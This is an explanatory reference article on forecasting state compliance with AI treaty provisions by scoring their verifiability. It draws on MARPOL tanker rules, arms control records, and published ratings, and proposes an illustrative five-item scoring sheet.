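# Scoring the verifiability of AI treaty provisions to choose compliance base rates

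## Treaty provisions, verification and base rates

Scoring treaty provisions for verifiability is a method for forecasting whether states will comply with a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI). A treaty usually contains several provisions, which are separate obligations that a state can keep or break independently. An AI treaty might limit the number of specialised chips that a country holds outside monitored sites, cap the computation used to train a model, ban some kinds of research and set rules for how companies deploy finished systems. For each provision, a forecaster scores how well other states could detect a breach, finds out how often states kept past provisions that were about as easy to check, and uses that frequency as the starting estimate.

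The method rests on an old idea in arms control that states behave differently when others can see what they do. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare the problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain by cooperating but each has a reason to defect. They argue that without a way to check on each other, states may be unable to make deals they would otherwise want. Their example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which the United States and the Soviet Union could conclude partly because methods for verifying missiles had improved. This argument is about which treaties states can make, and only the record of past provisions can support the further claim that verifiability predicts which provisions they keep.

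### Collecting information and judging compliance

Harack and colleagues define verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. It involves collecting information and judging whether the conduct in question amounts to a breach. States collect some of this information unilaterally, with satellites and intelligence services, and some cooperatively, when one state tries to demonstrate its compliance and another examines the evidence.

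A government may be able to collect evidence about a foreign data centre without being able to judge whether its use complies with a treaty. From satellite photographs and estimates of electricity use, it can learn that a large computing site exists and roughly how much hardware the site could hold. This is some help in judging compliance with a limit on hardware. It is much less help if the treaty limits training but lets states keep running existing models, because the site looks much the same from above in either use. Even a government that is confident of a breach may keep quiet to protect an intelligence source or to save the rest of the treaty.

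A provision's verifiability is how well other parties could detect a breach with the tools and access they have, so it changes as those tools and access change. Harack and colleagues rate several types of agreement twice, once as if states implemented them today and once assuming five years of serious effort. Pooling resources towards an international goal is rated verifiable both times. Rules on computations in data centres move from "No" to "Yes", while rules on AI-enabled weapons move only from "Very limited" to "Limited". The ratings use deliberately pessimistic technical assumptions, including that developers can spread a large training run over many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency. The assumption of five years of effort is more generous, since governments would have to start and pay for that work. If they did, a provision that nobody could check at signature might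 become checkable five years later.

### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the current one, and the base rate is how often the outcome of interest occurred in that set. To estimate whether a new restaurant will survive five years, a forecaster can start with the share of similar restaurants that did, then adjust for the cook and the location. For treaties, the outcome is compliance, so the base rate is the share of comparable provisions that states complied with.

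It is hard to decide which provisions are comparable. A cap on training runs can be grouped with arms control provisions, agreements between the United States and China, rules on technologies with both civilian and military uses, and many other sets, each of which may have a different base rate. A narrower set contains more similar cases, but fewer of them. In a set of ten provisions, changing the compliance verdict on one doubtful case moves the base rate by ten percentage points. Sorting by verifiability assumes that the ease of detecting a breach affects compliance enough to justify grouping otherwise dissimilar provisions.

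A single compliance rate for whole treaties is simpler, but it can be wrong both for provisions that are easy to check and for those that are hard to check. Suppose, for example, that states had concluded ten treaties, each with one provision of each kind, and that they kept the easy-to-check provision in nine treaties and the hard-to-check one in three. The compliance rate over all twenty provisions would be 12/20, or 60 per cent. That is 30 percentage points too low for the easy-to-check provisions and 30 points too high for the hard-to-check ones.

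Counting treaties instead of provisions makes matters worse, because the same conduct by states then produces different compliance rates under different counting rules. If a treaty counts as kept only when states kept both provisions, at least 9 + 3 − 10 = 2 and at most 3 treaties were kept, a rate of 20 or 30 per cent. If one kept provision is enough, the rate is 90 or 100 per cent. The mix of provisions also matters. For a new treaty with one easy provision and three hard ones, the separate rates imply that states will keep 0.9 + (3 × 0.3) = 1.8 of the four provisions on average, while the pooled rate implies 2.4.

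Treaty-level figures are natural to collect because treaties have names, dates and lists of members. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*, a project at Uppsala University on arms control agreements, includes counts of treaty commitments and withdrawals. In April 2026, a team at a research sprint held by the centre used its data to build a composite score for the intensity of verification across global arms control treaties. Such a score can help forecasters compare treaties, but they cannot use it to identify the weak obligation within a treaty.

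### What counts as keeping a provision

The outcome to forecast is whether the parties keep a provision for the first ten years after the obligation takes effect. That date may be well after signature and may differ between provisions of the same treaty. Ten years is long enough for governments and technology to change, and short enough that many past provisions have completed the period. Later withdrawals don't count against a provision. For example, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, in 2002, thirty years after it took effect, so the treaty's provisions would not be marked down for that withdrawal.

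A forecaster also has to decide in advance whose conduct counts and how serious a lapse must be to qualify as a failure. A late report from a minor party is a poor reason to record one. The parties also do not breach the treaty when they change a limit through a procedure they agreed on beforehand.

States can fail to keep a provision in two ways. In a hidden breach, a state breaks the provision while claiming to keep it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, but secretly ran a large biological weapons programme, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. In open abandonment, a state withdraws from a provision, suspends it or exceeds its limits without concealment, so other states can detect this without inspections. The United States openly abandoned the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when it gave notice that it was leaving.

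Verification bears mainly on hidden breaches. It raises the chance that others will catch a cheat, and so lowers the expected gain from cheating. A government that has decided to leave in public has already accepted that everyone will know. Let *h* be the probability of a hidden breach within ten years, and *a* the probability of open abandonment where no hidden breach has occurred. Then:

P(kept) = (1 − *h*) × (1 − *a*)

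If *h* is 0.4 and *a* is 0.2, again invented values, the parties keep the provision with probability 0.48. Better verification that cuts *h* to 0.1 raises this to 0.72. Perfect verification, with *h* at zero, raises it only to 0.80 if *a* stays at 0.2.

In practice *a* may change. A state that can no longer cheat unobserved may decide to leave openly instead. Detection can also end a treaty. The United States accused Russia of secretly developing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Harack and colleagues also describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, in which the openness that would demonstrate compliance is thought to make a state less secure. A government that finds inspections too revealing therefore has a motive to leave that it would not have had under a laxer treaty.

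Hidden breaches also distort the historical record. An observer in 1985, ten years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, would have had suspicions about the Soviet Union but no Soviet admission. Because some breaches never come to light, provisions that are hard to check tend to look better kept than they were. Open abandonment does not distort the record in this way. A base rate for a hard-to-check class is best read as the share of provisions that states kept, as far as anyone knows.

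### A draft agreement as the running example

Forecasting needs definite obligations, and a draft from November 2025 supplies them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out an agreement that would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, while leaving current applications in use. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that regards such systems as a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead the coalition and would be the initial members of its Executive Council, with a technical body to coordinate restrictions and verification. The main obligations are these:

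- States would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total measures the size of a run).
- They would locate existing AI chips, consolidate them in monitored facilities and track newly made ones.
- They would accept monitoring of how those chips are used, so that others can tell permitted work from forbidden training.
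- They would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or that would make the agreement harder to verify.
- They would control exports of AI chips and of the inputs for manufacturing them.
- They would put pressure on holdouts through measures such as sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt the development of superintelligence if that became necessary.

Methods of checking compliance vary a good deal across this list. Chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so a state can look for them with supply records, power monitoring and short-notice inspections. For the research ban, Scher and colleagues rely on methods such as interviews and whistleblowers. One compliance rate for the whole draft would average over obligations that have little in common.

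Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They offer it as an end goal, with a staged path towards it, and warn that advances in AI could make it less effective. The prospects had not improved much ten months later, when Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely and saw a possible opening only for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Any forecast about the draft therefore concerns only whether states would keep a provision if they adopted it.

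### AI agreements between states in December 2026

Existing agreements are much more modest. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, is a binding treaty, but its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States and China have understandings rather than treaties. They held a first dialogue on AI within their trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled another dialogue for November, though Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should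 always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side has explained how this will work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump nevertheless rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The United States tightened China's access to advanced chips that week, but through its own export controls rather than an agreement with China. None of the reported terms limits how many chips a state may hold, how large a training run may be or what research may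 go ahead. Because no such limit is in force between states, there is no record of compliance to count, and the base rates have to come from treaties on other subjects.

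## Oil tankers: two rules in one treaty with different compliance

The International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL) allows an unusually direct comparison of two treaty provisions. A conference at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the convention in November 1973, according to IMO's *MARPOL* (1998). It came to include two rules on oil from tankers: a limit on how much they could discharge at sea, and a requirement for equipment that left them with less to discharge. In *Regime design matters*, the political scientist Ronald Mitchell (1994) found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rule than with the discharge limit.

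Tankers discharged oil as a routine part of their voyages. After a delivery, a tanker would fill some of its empty cargo tanks with sea water as ballast, to keep the ship stable, and wash out the others. The water mixed with oil clinging to the tank walls, and the crew pumped the mixture overboard before reaching the next port because that was the cheapest way to get rid of it. In a case study for students, *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, Mitchell (1995) puts the clinging oil at about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tons per voyage for an average tanker. Across the world's fleet, this came to a million tons or more a year, about twice as much as accidents spilled.

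### The discharge limits and the equipment rule

MARPOL required tankers to meet three limits on oil discharges. Within 50 miles of a coast, and in specially protected areas, a discharge could leave no visible trace of oil on the water. Elsewhere, a tanker could discharge at most 60 litres of oil per mile. Over a whole ballast voyage, it could discharge at most 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity. This last limit was the strictest. If 0.4 per cent of a 100,000-ton cargo clung to the tanks, a crew that used to pump all this residue overboard had to cut its discharges by a factor of 60, from 400 tons to less than 7.

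The equipment rule covered how owners built and fitted out their ships. Segregated ballast tanks carry only ballast, so the sea water normally stays out of the cargo tanks. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of sea water, which leaves less oily water to dispose of. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated ballast tanks, and later ones needed both.

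Mitchell's case study sets out who could detect a breach of each rule and who could act on it:

| Rule | Where others could detect a breach | Who could punish it |
|---|---|---|
| No visible oil near coasts | At sea, by air and naval patrols | Courts of the state that detected it |
| At most 60 litres per mile elsewhere | At sea, by air and naval patrols | Courts of the flag state, where the owner had registered the ship |
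| At most 1/15,000 of capacity per voyage | In oil-exporting ports, by inspectors | Courts of the detecting state or the flag state |
| Segregated ballast tanks, crude oil washing or both | In any port, and during construction | Courts of the detecting state, which could also detain the ship |

A patrol had to be in the right place at the right time to catch a discharge, and a case on the high seas then went to the flag state. Mitchell notes that countries with strong shipping interests had little desire to regulate tankers, while countries with strong environmental interests had little ability to do so. British figures suggest that reports rarely led to punishment. Hansard (1993), the official record of the UK Parliament, lists 195 reported discharges into British waters in 1991 and two successful prosecutions. The count covers ships of all kinds and omits prosecutions by some port authorities,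 so the rate for tankers may have been different. Hansard (1995) mentions three cases from 1990 to 1994 that Britain had referred to flag states. Britain had not yet heard the outcome of any of them.

The 1/15,000 limit is a stranger case because breaches were easy to detect. A tanker that had kept its oily residues on board would arrive at the loading port with some still in its tanks. If an inspector found clean tanks, he could safely assume that the crew had dumped the residues on the way. But this method depended on oil-exporting states choosing to inspect the tankers that loaded at their ports.

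By contrast, a ship built without ballast tanks continues to lack them, so inspectors could check for them in every port it visited for as long as it was in service. They could also rely on an existing system of checks. According to Global Maritime Forum's *Strengthening maritime governance*, private classification societies today usually survey and certify ships on behalf of flag states, and port states inspect foreign ships and can detain them. A ship held in port earns nothing, so detention hurts its owner at once, and the port state doesn't have to wait for a verdict.

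### How Mitchell explains the difference

In his book on the same subject, Mitchell (1994), in *Intentional oil pollution at sea*, gave the chapter on discharge limits the subtitle "A Failed Strategy" and the one on equipment standards "A Successful Strategy". His argument for crediting the design of the rules has four premises:

1. Both rules regulated the same countries.
2. They did so over the same period.
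3. Both gave the people they regulated a strong economic incentive to break them.
4. Compliance with the equipment rule was nevertheless much higher.

If all four hold, the difference can't come from the character of the countries or the politics of the time, and it is hard to attribute to one rule imposing little burden. Mitchell concludes that it came from features of the rules and their enforcement arrangements. Comparing two separate treaties would have given much weaker evidence, because the members, dates and underlying problem would probably all have differed.

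The costs make the result more striking. Segregated ballast tanks added about $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner. The discharge limits called for careful handling of the oil, which could save $17,000 a voyage. The US National Academies' *Inputs of Petroleum Hydrocarbons into the Oceans Due to Transportation Activities* assumes 15 voyages a year for tankers of 125,000 to 175,000 deadweight tonnes. At that rate, ignoring interest and inflation, the tanks would cost $5 million + (300 × $1,500) = $5.45 million over 20 years, while careful handling would save 300 × $17,000 = $5.1 million. Oil companies had proposed and supported the discharge limits. Most shipping states objected to the equipment rule and accepted it largely to avert an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

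These figures also raise a doubt about the third premise, because if careful handling saved money, it isn't obvious why anyone had an incentive to break the discharge limits. Probably the people who did the work were not the ones who gained the savings. Oil companies owned the cargo, and Mitchell reports that they liked the 1/15,000 limit because it forced independent tanker owners to conserve oil that they would otherwise have dumped. Independent owners who did not own the oil had less to gain from saving it. If so, the premise holds for independent operators but is doubtful for oil companies that carried their own cargo.

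The premise is also weaker for older ships, whose owners could comply in a way that benefited them. Barker and Allsop, of BP's shipping company, write in *Crude Oil Washing Implementation and Operating Procedures* that crude oil washing reduced the time spent washing tanks with water and got rid of sludge build-up. A 1978 conference accepted it as an alternative to segregated ballast on existing tankers, which let owners keep their full cargo capacity. Ships built from 1980 onwards are therefore the hard test of the equipment rule, because their owners had to pay for segregated tanks.

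Another difference is that Mitchell compared the behaviour of tanker owners and crews, whereas a forecast for an AI treaty is about whether states keep a provision. Roginko (1994), in *Domestic Compliance with International Environmental Agreements*, observes that arms control treaties mostly regulate governments, while environmental treaties often aim at companies and individuals whom governments only partly control. A forecaster can take from the tanker case the direction of the difference in compliance between an easily checked rule and a poorly checked one, but the share of ships that complied is not a base rate for states.

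### Detection, punishment and opportunity

Mitchell concludes that the design of the rules mattered. Scoring provisions for verifiability requires the narrower claim that ease of detection mattered, and the tanker case doesn't establish it. Mitchell gives four reasons for the equipment rule's success, and only the first is about verifiability in the strict sense. The rule made conduct more transparent, it came with strong and credible sanctions, it cost governments little to implement because they could build on existing institutions, and it prevented violations instead of merely deterring them.

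His case study asks students to consider six factors that might predict compliance: industry support, the cost of complying, ease of monitoring, ease of punishment, the number of opportunities for violation, and states' willingness to enforce. Industry support and cost both favoured the discharge limits, so neither can explain why compliance with them was worse. Monitoring, punishment and opportunity all favoured the equipment rule, and enforcement probably did too. Comparing only one pair of rules can't show how much each of these four factors contributed.

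An owner has fewer chances to break the equipment rule than a captain has to break the discharge rule. The owner decides whether to install ballast tanks once, when ordering the ship, and needs a shipyard to build it and someone to certify it. The captain decides what to do with oily water on every ballast voyage. If a crew obeys the discharge limits on 99 per cent of voyages, and each voyage is independent of the others, the chance of no violations over ten years at 15 voyages a year is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. For a fleet of such ships, the expected compliance rate is 99 per cent if one counts voyages and 22 per cent if one counts ships with no violations. This arithmetic may explain some of the difference in compliance between a rule on equipment and a rule on conduct, even if inspectors are equally good at catching breaches of both.

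A better test would compare rules that differ in only one of these respects. MARPOL comes close to providing such a test for punishment. The same kinds of patrol watched for breaches of the coastal limit and the 60-litre limit, but a state that detected a breach could prosecute it near the coast, while only the flag state could do so further out. Lower compliance on the high seas would suggest that punishment matters apart from detection, though patrols are presumably thinner there and visible oil is a simpler standard than a quantity per mile. Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, later noted that a single case often can't reveal which of several features explains an outcome, and that states design agreements to suit the problem, so the design is not an independent cause. The tanker comparison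 partly avoids this second difficulty because both rules dealt with the same problem. States' choices about what to sign are a separate source of distortion.

If breaches that are easy to detect are usually also easy to punish, a verifiability score will predict compliance reasonably well, whether detection or punishment is the cause. The score is less reliable for breaches that are easy to detect but hard to punish. A port state could detain a tanker whatever flag it flew, but other parties to an AI treaty might detect a breach by the United States or China with great confidence and still have no good way to punish it. The tanker case gives little reason to expect that detection alone would produce high compliance in that situation.

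### Later estimates of discharges

Official estimates from the same decade appear to contradict Mitchell, but they are assumptions that researchers made to calculate how much oil reached the sea. An IMO study in 1990 put compliance with the maximum discharge quantities at 80 per cent for the smallest tankers and 99 per cent for the largest. For the fleet of 1999, the National Academies raised the lower figure to 90 per cent because port states had stepped up their oversight and new rules on management and training had encouraged more careful operation. Nobody had counted the ships that complied. When crews can break a rule unseen, even official compliance figures may be educated guesses, and a base rate built from them would be no more reliable.

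The calculation also separates the number of breaches from the harm they do. If every tanker complied, the fleet would discharge 7,396 tonnes of cargo oil a year. With the assumed rate of breaches the total is 36,437 tonnes, almost five times as much. About 8 per cent of the tankers account for about 81 per cent of the oil. A compliance rate of 92 per cent sounds like success, but here it goes with a large failure to meet the aim of the rule. (Even the higher total is far below the million tons a year of earlier decades. The methods behind the two figures differ, and so many things about tankers changed in between that the equipment rule can't take all the credit.)

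In the same model, segregated tanks and double hulls reduce discharges even when crews misbehave. MARPOL also requires monitors that measure the oil content of what a ship pumps overboard, but these can fail or crews can bypass them. When that happens, a crude oil carrier with segregated tanks or a double hull discharges an estimated 38 tonnes a year, compared with about 500 tonnes for a carrier without them. The difference arises because a ship that keeps its ballast apart from its cargo has much less oily water to dump.

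### Replacing a rule on conduct with a rule on equipment

Treaty designers have learned that they can sometimes replace a rule on what people do with a rule on what they own. Roginko describes the trade-off. Requirements to install a technology are simpler to understand and enforce, but they are inefficient because they prevent people from reaching the same result more cheaply. Performance standards leave that freedom, but states can enforce them only as far as they can monitor performance reliably. MARPOL's equipment rule was easier to enforce, but each set of tanks cost $5 million.

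The replacement works only with some kinds of equipment. Ballast tanks are part of the ship's structure and reduce pollution without much help from the crew. An inspector in port can confirm that an oil monitor is on board, but its presence is little evidence that the crew used it at sea. Roginko also warns that perfect compliance with the wrong rule can leave a treaty's aims unmet. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate separately whether the parties will keep the equipment rule and whether keeping it will prevent the conduct the treaty is meant to stop.

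In an AI treaty, a limit on chips would relate to a cap on training runs roughly as MARPOL's equipment rule relates to its discharge limits. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes both, just as MARPOL kept its discharge limits when it had the equipment rule. Inspectors can verify an equipment rule only if they can reach the equipment. Ship Management International's *When ‘shadow’ ships break maritime laws* describes older tankers that carry sanctioned oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela under obscure or even fraudulent flags, often without insurance or certification from the established bodies. An inspector could see the ballast tanks on these ships as easily as on any other, but would have to get on board first.

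## How to score the verifiability of a single provision

The equipment rule for tankers was clearly more verifiable than the discharge limits, but comparing a missile limit with a ban on biological weapons, or either of them with a cap on training runs, requires a common scale. Researchers have published at least three relevant ratings, but these cover whole treaties, technologies and broad kinds of AI agreement, so a forecaster would have to adapt them to score a single provision.

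### Three published ratings

The Composite Verification Intensity Score, which came out of the two-day sprint at the Alva Myrdal Centre, rates treaties from 0 to 100. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues applied it to 31 of the 128 agreements in the Centre's database (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026). They gave a weight of 2.0 each to the number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access, and 1.5 each to whether inspections start automatically and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover. They gave lower weights to the independence of the inspectors and to provisions on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. Users can change the weights and see how the ranking changes.

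START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, has the highest score, 58.69. New START, signed in 2010, scores 56.84 and the INF Treaty 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention scores only 18.82, and the Seabed Treaty, which keeps nuclear weapons off the ocean floor, 13.82. Wan and colleagues wanted to know whether states build stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. They found an average difference of 13.97 points between high-risk and low-risk treaties, but with many exceptions. They thought the politics of the negotiations explained these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons did.

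A score based on inspection machinery can mislead, because a treaty may have a lot of machinery when its promises are hard to check and none when they are easy to check. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one of the cases in *Dual Use Deception* by Vaynman and Volpe (2023), limited battleships without any cooperative monitoring. Foreign intelligence services could recognise a battleship under construction by its large guns and heavy armour, which merchant ships lacked. The score would probably put this treaty near the bottom, although other navies had little trouble counting the battleships it limited.

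Vaynman and Volpe themselves rate technologies. They cover 24 that states have used to arm themselves, and end up with 29 episodes because some technologies changed enough to need a separate rating for each period. They use two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily others can tell military from civilian uses. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and so how much an inspector might learn about other things while checking it. The codebook by Vaynman and Volpe breaks distinguishability down into four attributes:

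- physical properties, such as size and shape
- the development process, and how far it differs between military and civilian versions
- doctrine and deployment, meaning where and how states use the technology
- the speed with which a state could convert a civilian version into a weapon

To score integration, coders rate the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, separately for the military and civilian sides. They then weigh the attributes and reduce each dimension to "high" or "low". Components that can't be weapons by themselves, such as semiconductors, are not among the 24.

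These dimensions are useful for scoring provisions, but how easy a promise is to check depends on what it prohibits as well as on the technology. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and the Biological Weapons Convention later prohibited states from producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The ban on use is easier to check because an attack has victims and witnesses, whereas a fermenter that produces a biological agent may stand in an ordinary vaccine plant. Also, Vaynman and Volpe tried to explain whether states reached agreements and what form these took, but did not study how well states kept them.

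The ratings by Harack and colleagues are the closest in subject because they concern AI agreements. They also rate the sharing of AI chips or of knowledge about AI risks as verifiable "with political limitations", both today and after five years of effort. Detecting and responding to computational emergencies is rated "No" today and "Maybe" after five years of effort. These categories are too broad for scoring single provisions. One rating for regulating computations in data centres covers both caps on training and rules on deployment, and a forecaster needs to know whether these differ in verifiability. The "political limitations" also depend on whether the state sharing the chips or knowledge can tolerate the risk of misuse, which is a separate question from detection.

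### How the US government has graded provisions

American officials have judged the verifiability of individual provisions for decades. A federal law, the U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance*, requires the Secretary of State to report to Congress on how far the United States can verify the "components" of each arms control agreement it concludes.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor* (1979) graded confidence in monitoring the provisions of SALT II, a treaty that limited American and Soviet missiles and bombers, as high, high-moderate, moderate or low. Most provisions that required counting weapons got one of the top two grades. Limits on the quality of weapons were harder to monitor, and a few provisions got the lowest grade. The grades covered only the uncertainty of the monitoring, not how much a missed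 violation would matter militarily.

Verifiability varied just as widely within START I, the treaty with the highest score for verification intensity. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (1992), the United States could count deployed missiles in silos with "virtual certainty". It could not reliably determine from intelligence alone how many warheads a deployed missile carried, although ten inspections a year would help. Its ability to monitor Russia's stored mobile missiles was "questionable".

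These reports are valuable evidence for scoring past provisions, especially because officials wrote them before anyone knew how well states would comply. But they don't provide a scale that others can apply, because they rest on classified estimates of what one government could detect, and it isn't clear how "questionable" in 1992 compares with "low" in 1979.

### An illustrative sheet with five items

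The sheet below is this reference's own illustration, and nobody has tested whether its totals predict compliance. Each item scores 0, 1 or 2.

| Item | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace: a breach leaves evidence | Little or none | Evidence that is faint or short-lived | Large and lasting evidence |
| Distinguishability: others can tell a breach from permitted activity | They cannot, with the access they have | They can, but only from close up | They can from a distance |
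| Access: verifiers have the access they need, and states can tolerate it | States refuse it or find it too revealing | States allow part of it | States allow all of it, or verifiers need none |
| Timing: detection comes early enough for a response | Only after the violator has gained what it wanted | In time to limit the gain | Before the violator gains much |
| Undeclared activity: verifiers can find breaches at sites that nobody has reported | They have no good method | They would find large ones | They would find any that matter |

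A total of 8 to 10 puts a provision in the high class, 4 to 7 in the middle class and 0 to 3 in the low class. However, a provision that scores zero for trace or distinguishability is in the low class whatever its total. Without this rule, a provision whose breach left no evidence could still score 8 from the other items and be classed as highly verifiable.

Trace and distinguishability are easy to confuse. A satellite photograph can clearly show a data centre without showing what it is used for. Nuclear technology poses the same problem, since one plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets inspectors go inside, so a scorer could give the ban on making bombs a 1 for distinguishability. Without that right of access, the score would be 0. The lack of access would then count against the provision twice, which seems right when access is the only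 way to recognise a breach.

The access item covers both what a treaty allows and what governments will accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. As Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*, inspectors were needed because seismograph readings could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but the inspectors might also spy. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. In the START negotiations, the United States wanted to monitor the plants that made solid rocket motors, which would have made hidden mobile missiles easier to find. It dropped the demand after the Soviets resisted, in return for Soviet concessions on American bombers.

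Integration affects how much access states can tolerate. Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections partly because nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but did not raise a wider danger to national security. Inspectors could learn much more at a site where companies, soldiers and spies all use the same equipment.

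On timing, the CIA's *SALT II*, a paper on verifying that treaty, defines verification as adequate if the chance of timely discovery is high enough to deter a significant violation. A new missile force takes years to build, so even slow detection may leave time for a response. But an AI developer can copy a finished model at once. Daley points out that a system that detects a forbidden training run only after the model has been copied gives other states information but no warning. Late detection can still deter a government that fears punishment, so a zero for timing does not automatically put a provision in the low class.

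*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between verifying declared activity and detecting undeclared activity. Verifiers must confirm that owners are using their AI chips as reported, and that nobody is using other chips in secret. They can succeed at the first task and fail at the second. Before START I took effect, the Director of Central Intelligence could neither confirm nor refute the Soviet figures for missiles in storage, but he judged that the Soviet Union had not hidden several hundred or more. Such evidence supports a score of 1, because verifiers could rule out a large secret stock but not a small one.

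A provision's score also depends on the number written into it. SALT II prohibited changes of more than 5 per cent in an existing missile's throw-weight, which is roughly the load it can carry. *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, suggests that the available techniques might detect a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence. A limit of 30 per cent would presumably have been much easier to check. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) find a similar dependence for AI: current methods can find a large data centre, but perhaps not a facility the size of a single rack of computers. They expect that as treaties need to control smaller amounts of computation, the search for hidden sites will fail before the monitoring of known sites or the tracking of new chips does. A scorer therefore needs to know the size of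 a computing limit before rating it.

Three provisions show how the sheet works:

| Provision | Trace | Distinguishability | Access | Timing | Undeclared activity | Total | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I: deployed missiles in silos | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | High |
| START I: mobile missiles in storage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Middle |
| Biological Weapons Convention: no production | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Low |

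Other scorers might disagree with some of these numbers. The stored missiles could lose a point for undeclared activity without changing class, and the ban on biological weapons would stay in the low class even if its total rose to 7, as long as it still scored zero for distinguishability. Disagreements matter more for provisions with totals of 3, 4, 7 or 8, because a difference of one point can change their class.

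Weighting the five items equally is another arbitrary choice. Wan and colleagues also had to choose weights for treaties, but they let users see the effect of changing them. Someone using the five items can do the same by counting each one double in turn. If a provision then changes class, its original class depended partly on the weights.

### Combining several checks

Verifiers rarely depend on a single method. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) expect that many mechanisms that are inadequate alone could together form an effective system. Combining methods helps less if they fail for the same reasons.

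Suppose that three checks each catch 40 per cent of breaches. If they are independent, a breach escapes all of them with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so together they catch about 78 per cent. For *n* independent checks with detection probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the general formula is:

P(detected) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Now suppose that all three checks require access to the same building. Let *q* be the probability that inspectors get in, and *c* the probability that each check catches a breach once they are inside. Each check still catches 40 per cent of breaches overall, so *q* × *c* = 0.4. Together, the three checks catch a share of breaches equal to *q* × [1 − (1 − *c*)³]. If inspectors always get in, this share is 78 per cent, as before. If they get in half the time, *c* is 0.8 and the share falls to about 50 per cent. If they get in only 40 per cent of the time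 but catch every breach once inside, the share is 40 per cent, and the second and third checks add nothing.

Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification for AI. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use devices attached to the chips to intercept data or measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. A full version of any layer could in principle verify compliance alone. The layers work very differently, but they may share weaknesses. Neither type of attached device can monitor chips in an unknown building. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on people who know about a breach, so a government could weaken both by involving only a few loyal people. A scorer should therefore look for anything that could defeat several checks at once before multiplying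 probabilities.

Additional checks also produce additional false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 5 per cent of compliant sites, together they will flag 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, of those sites. Among 1,000 sites of which 10 are in breach, they would flag about 8 of the sites in breach and 141 of the compliant ones. If verifiers acted only when at least two checks flagged a site, they would cut the false alarms to about 7 but catch only 3 or 4 of the 10 breaches. SIPRI's book describes the same trade-off, in which a system that ignores more false alarms also misses more violations. Scorers should use the detection rate that remains once verifiers have chosen a rate of false alarms they can handle.

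### Disagreement between scorers

The sheet requires judgement, so two careful people will sometimes put the same provision in different classes. The simplest way to find out how often this happens is to have them score a set of provisions separately, from the same evidence, and write a reason for each score before they compare results.

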